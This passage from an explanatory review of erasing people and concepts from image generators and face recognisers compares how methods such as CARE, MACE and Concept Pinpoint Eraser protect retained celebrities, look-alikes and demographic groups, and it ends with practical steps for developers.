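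CARE seems to need the opposite approach. When Upman and colleagues filled its retain set with people related to Bruce Lee, the erasure became weaker and the damage to Tom Cruise increased, with an FID of 9.98 against 6.53 for their usual set. Their explanation, that CARE then protects part of the target's own identity, accounts for the weaker erasure but not for the extra damage. The two methods may respond differently because adaptive sampling trains the model to give particular answers about a neighbour, whereas CARE protects every direction that the neighbour uses, including those shared with the target.

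### Who is missing from the retain set?

The retain set largely determines what each of these methods protects. In face recognition, accuracy fell for people outside the retain set even when it rose for people in it. In image generators, Lee and colleagues found that after MACE erased 50 celebrities, the detector still recognised 84.6 per cent of the celebrities meant to be kept, some of whom were in MACE's retain set. When MACE erased 100 artists' styles instead, recognition of the same celebrities fell to 10.8 per cent. Concept Pinpoint Eraser kept it at 89.8 per cent, so a gate can protect distant concepts that are not in the retain set.

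Close neighbours outside the retain set are a harder case. In CRCE's test on objects, recognition rose by 4 points for concepts in the retain set and fell by 1 point for those held back. The celebrity test showed hardly any difference between the two groups, but the held-back names came from the same ChatGPT lists as the others. Brad Pitt, for example, was held back while the model trained on Leonardo DiCaprio and Matt Damon. A language model cannot list people it has no information about, so we can infer little from this test about somebody who resembles Tom Cruise but is not a film star.

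In *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose what a model should keep without naming other people. They put the target's name into thousands of different sentences and model the distribution of its embeddings. They use typical embeddings as the material to erase, and those at the edge of the distribution, where the target is only faintly present, as the material to keep.

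With this method they erased 2,072 celebrities, styles and characters at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and asked people to judge the pictures. Judges recognised 69 per cent of the retained celebrities, compared with 54 per cent for Concept Pinpoint Eraser and 47 per cent for MACE. The study gives no score for the unaltered model, but a method that barely erased anything scored 90 per cent, so even the best result is probably a loss of about 20 points. When they erased only 50 celebrities, the loss was 1.5 points, though a detector rather than people judged those pictures. A method may therefore do serious damage on a long list even if it looks almost harmless on a short one.

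Sampling from the edge of the distribution did not clearly work better than using a list of named concepts similar to the target. In the smaller test, recognition of retained celebrities was 89.4 per cent with edge samples and random noise, and 89.5 per cent with the list. The researchers report only averages, so it is unknown whether either approach protects a look-alike who is not on the list.

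### Does any method protect demographic groups?

None of these six methods includes a demographic constraint. Xue and colleagues asked for celebrities of varied gender, ethnicity and age when choosing whom to erase, but they did not report results by group or require the same variety among the people to keep.

Constraints do exist for a different task, deleting people's records from simple classifiers. Oesterling and colleagues' fairness penalty maintained accuracy after they deleted 5 or 20 per cent of the records. De Min and colleagues' reweighting also protects groups that lose much of their data. Neither experiment shows what trade-offs would come with protecting the look-alikes of an erased person.

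Haruna and colleagues describe a trade-off between forgetting and fairness, but none of their methods has a fairness constraint. Much of the trade-off also follows from their measure, which counts the forgotten group's own loss as unfairness.

A simple constraint for erasure would set a limit on the loss of the worst-affected group:

minimise the erasure error, provided that no group's average loss exceeds L

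Nobody has measured how much this constraint would weaken forgetting. The effect would probably be small if the worst-affected group were far from the target, and larger if it contained the closest look-alikes. In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, protecting the tiger cut the erasure of the cat from 50 to 14 per cent. The constraint could also fail to prevent heavy losses to a few individuals, which a group's average hides. Developers would also need to know the race or sex of the retained people, which is sensitive information.

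### What a developer could do today

A developer who receives a request should first check whether the model needs to change at all. With a face recogniser, deleting the person's gallery entry may be enough. If the model does have to change, the evidence supports these steps:

1. Write separate lists of what to erase and what to keep, and have a person check them. CRCE's lists preserved many more celebrities than ESD alone, but the damage to Batman shows what one careless description can do.
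2. Choose an anchor close to the target, which did the least damage among the effective anchors in Bui and colleagues' tests on objects. For people, avoid redirecting requests to a real person. Seo and colleagues blended three celebrities into a face that resembled none of them, although they excluded the people they blended from their test of collateral damage.
3. Include a term that penalises changes to retained entities. Such a term nearly eliminated the drift towards the anchor in PIU, and removing it from Concept Pinpoint Eraser cost other celebrities 16 points. If the model covers many kinds of subject, add a gate as well.
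4. Use the model's own embeddings to find the retained examples most at risk, and train on them more often. This helped Xu and colleagues, and Choi and colleagues found that leaving neighbours out of the retain set made retention worse without improving forgetting. With a method like CARE, compare a retain set of close neighbours with a more varied one first.
5. Keep some look-alikes from every demographic group out of training, and test them before and after the erasure. The gap between insiders and outsiders in face recognition shows why testing only the retain set is misleading.
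6. Set the strength of the erasure by looking at the target and these held-back people together. CARE went from hardly erasing Bruce Lee to erasing him almost completely between two neighbouring settings, so a value that works for one person may fail for another.
7. Repeat the tests as the number of erased people grows, and keep the old weights. A method that cost other celebrities 2 or 3 points after 50 erasures kept barely half of them recognisable after about 2,000.
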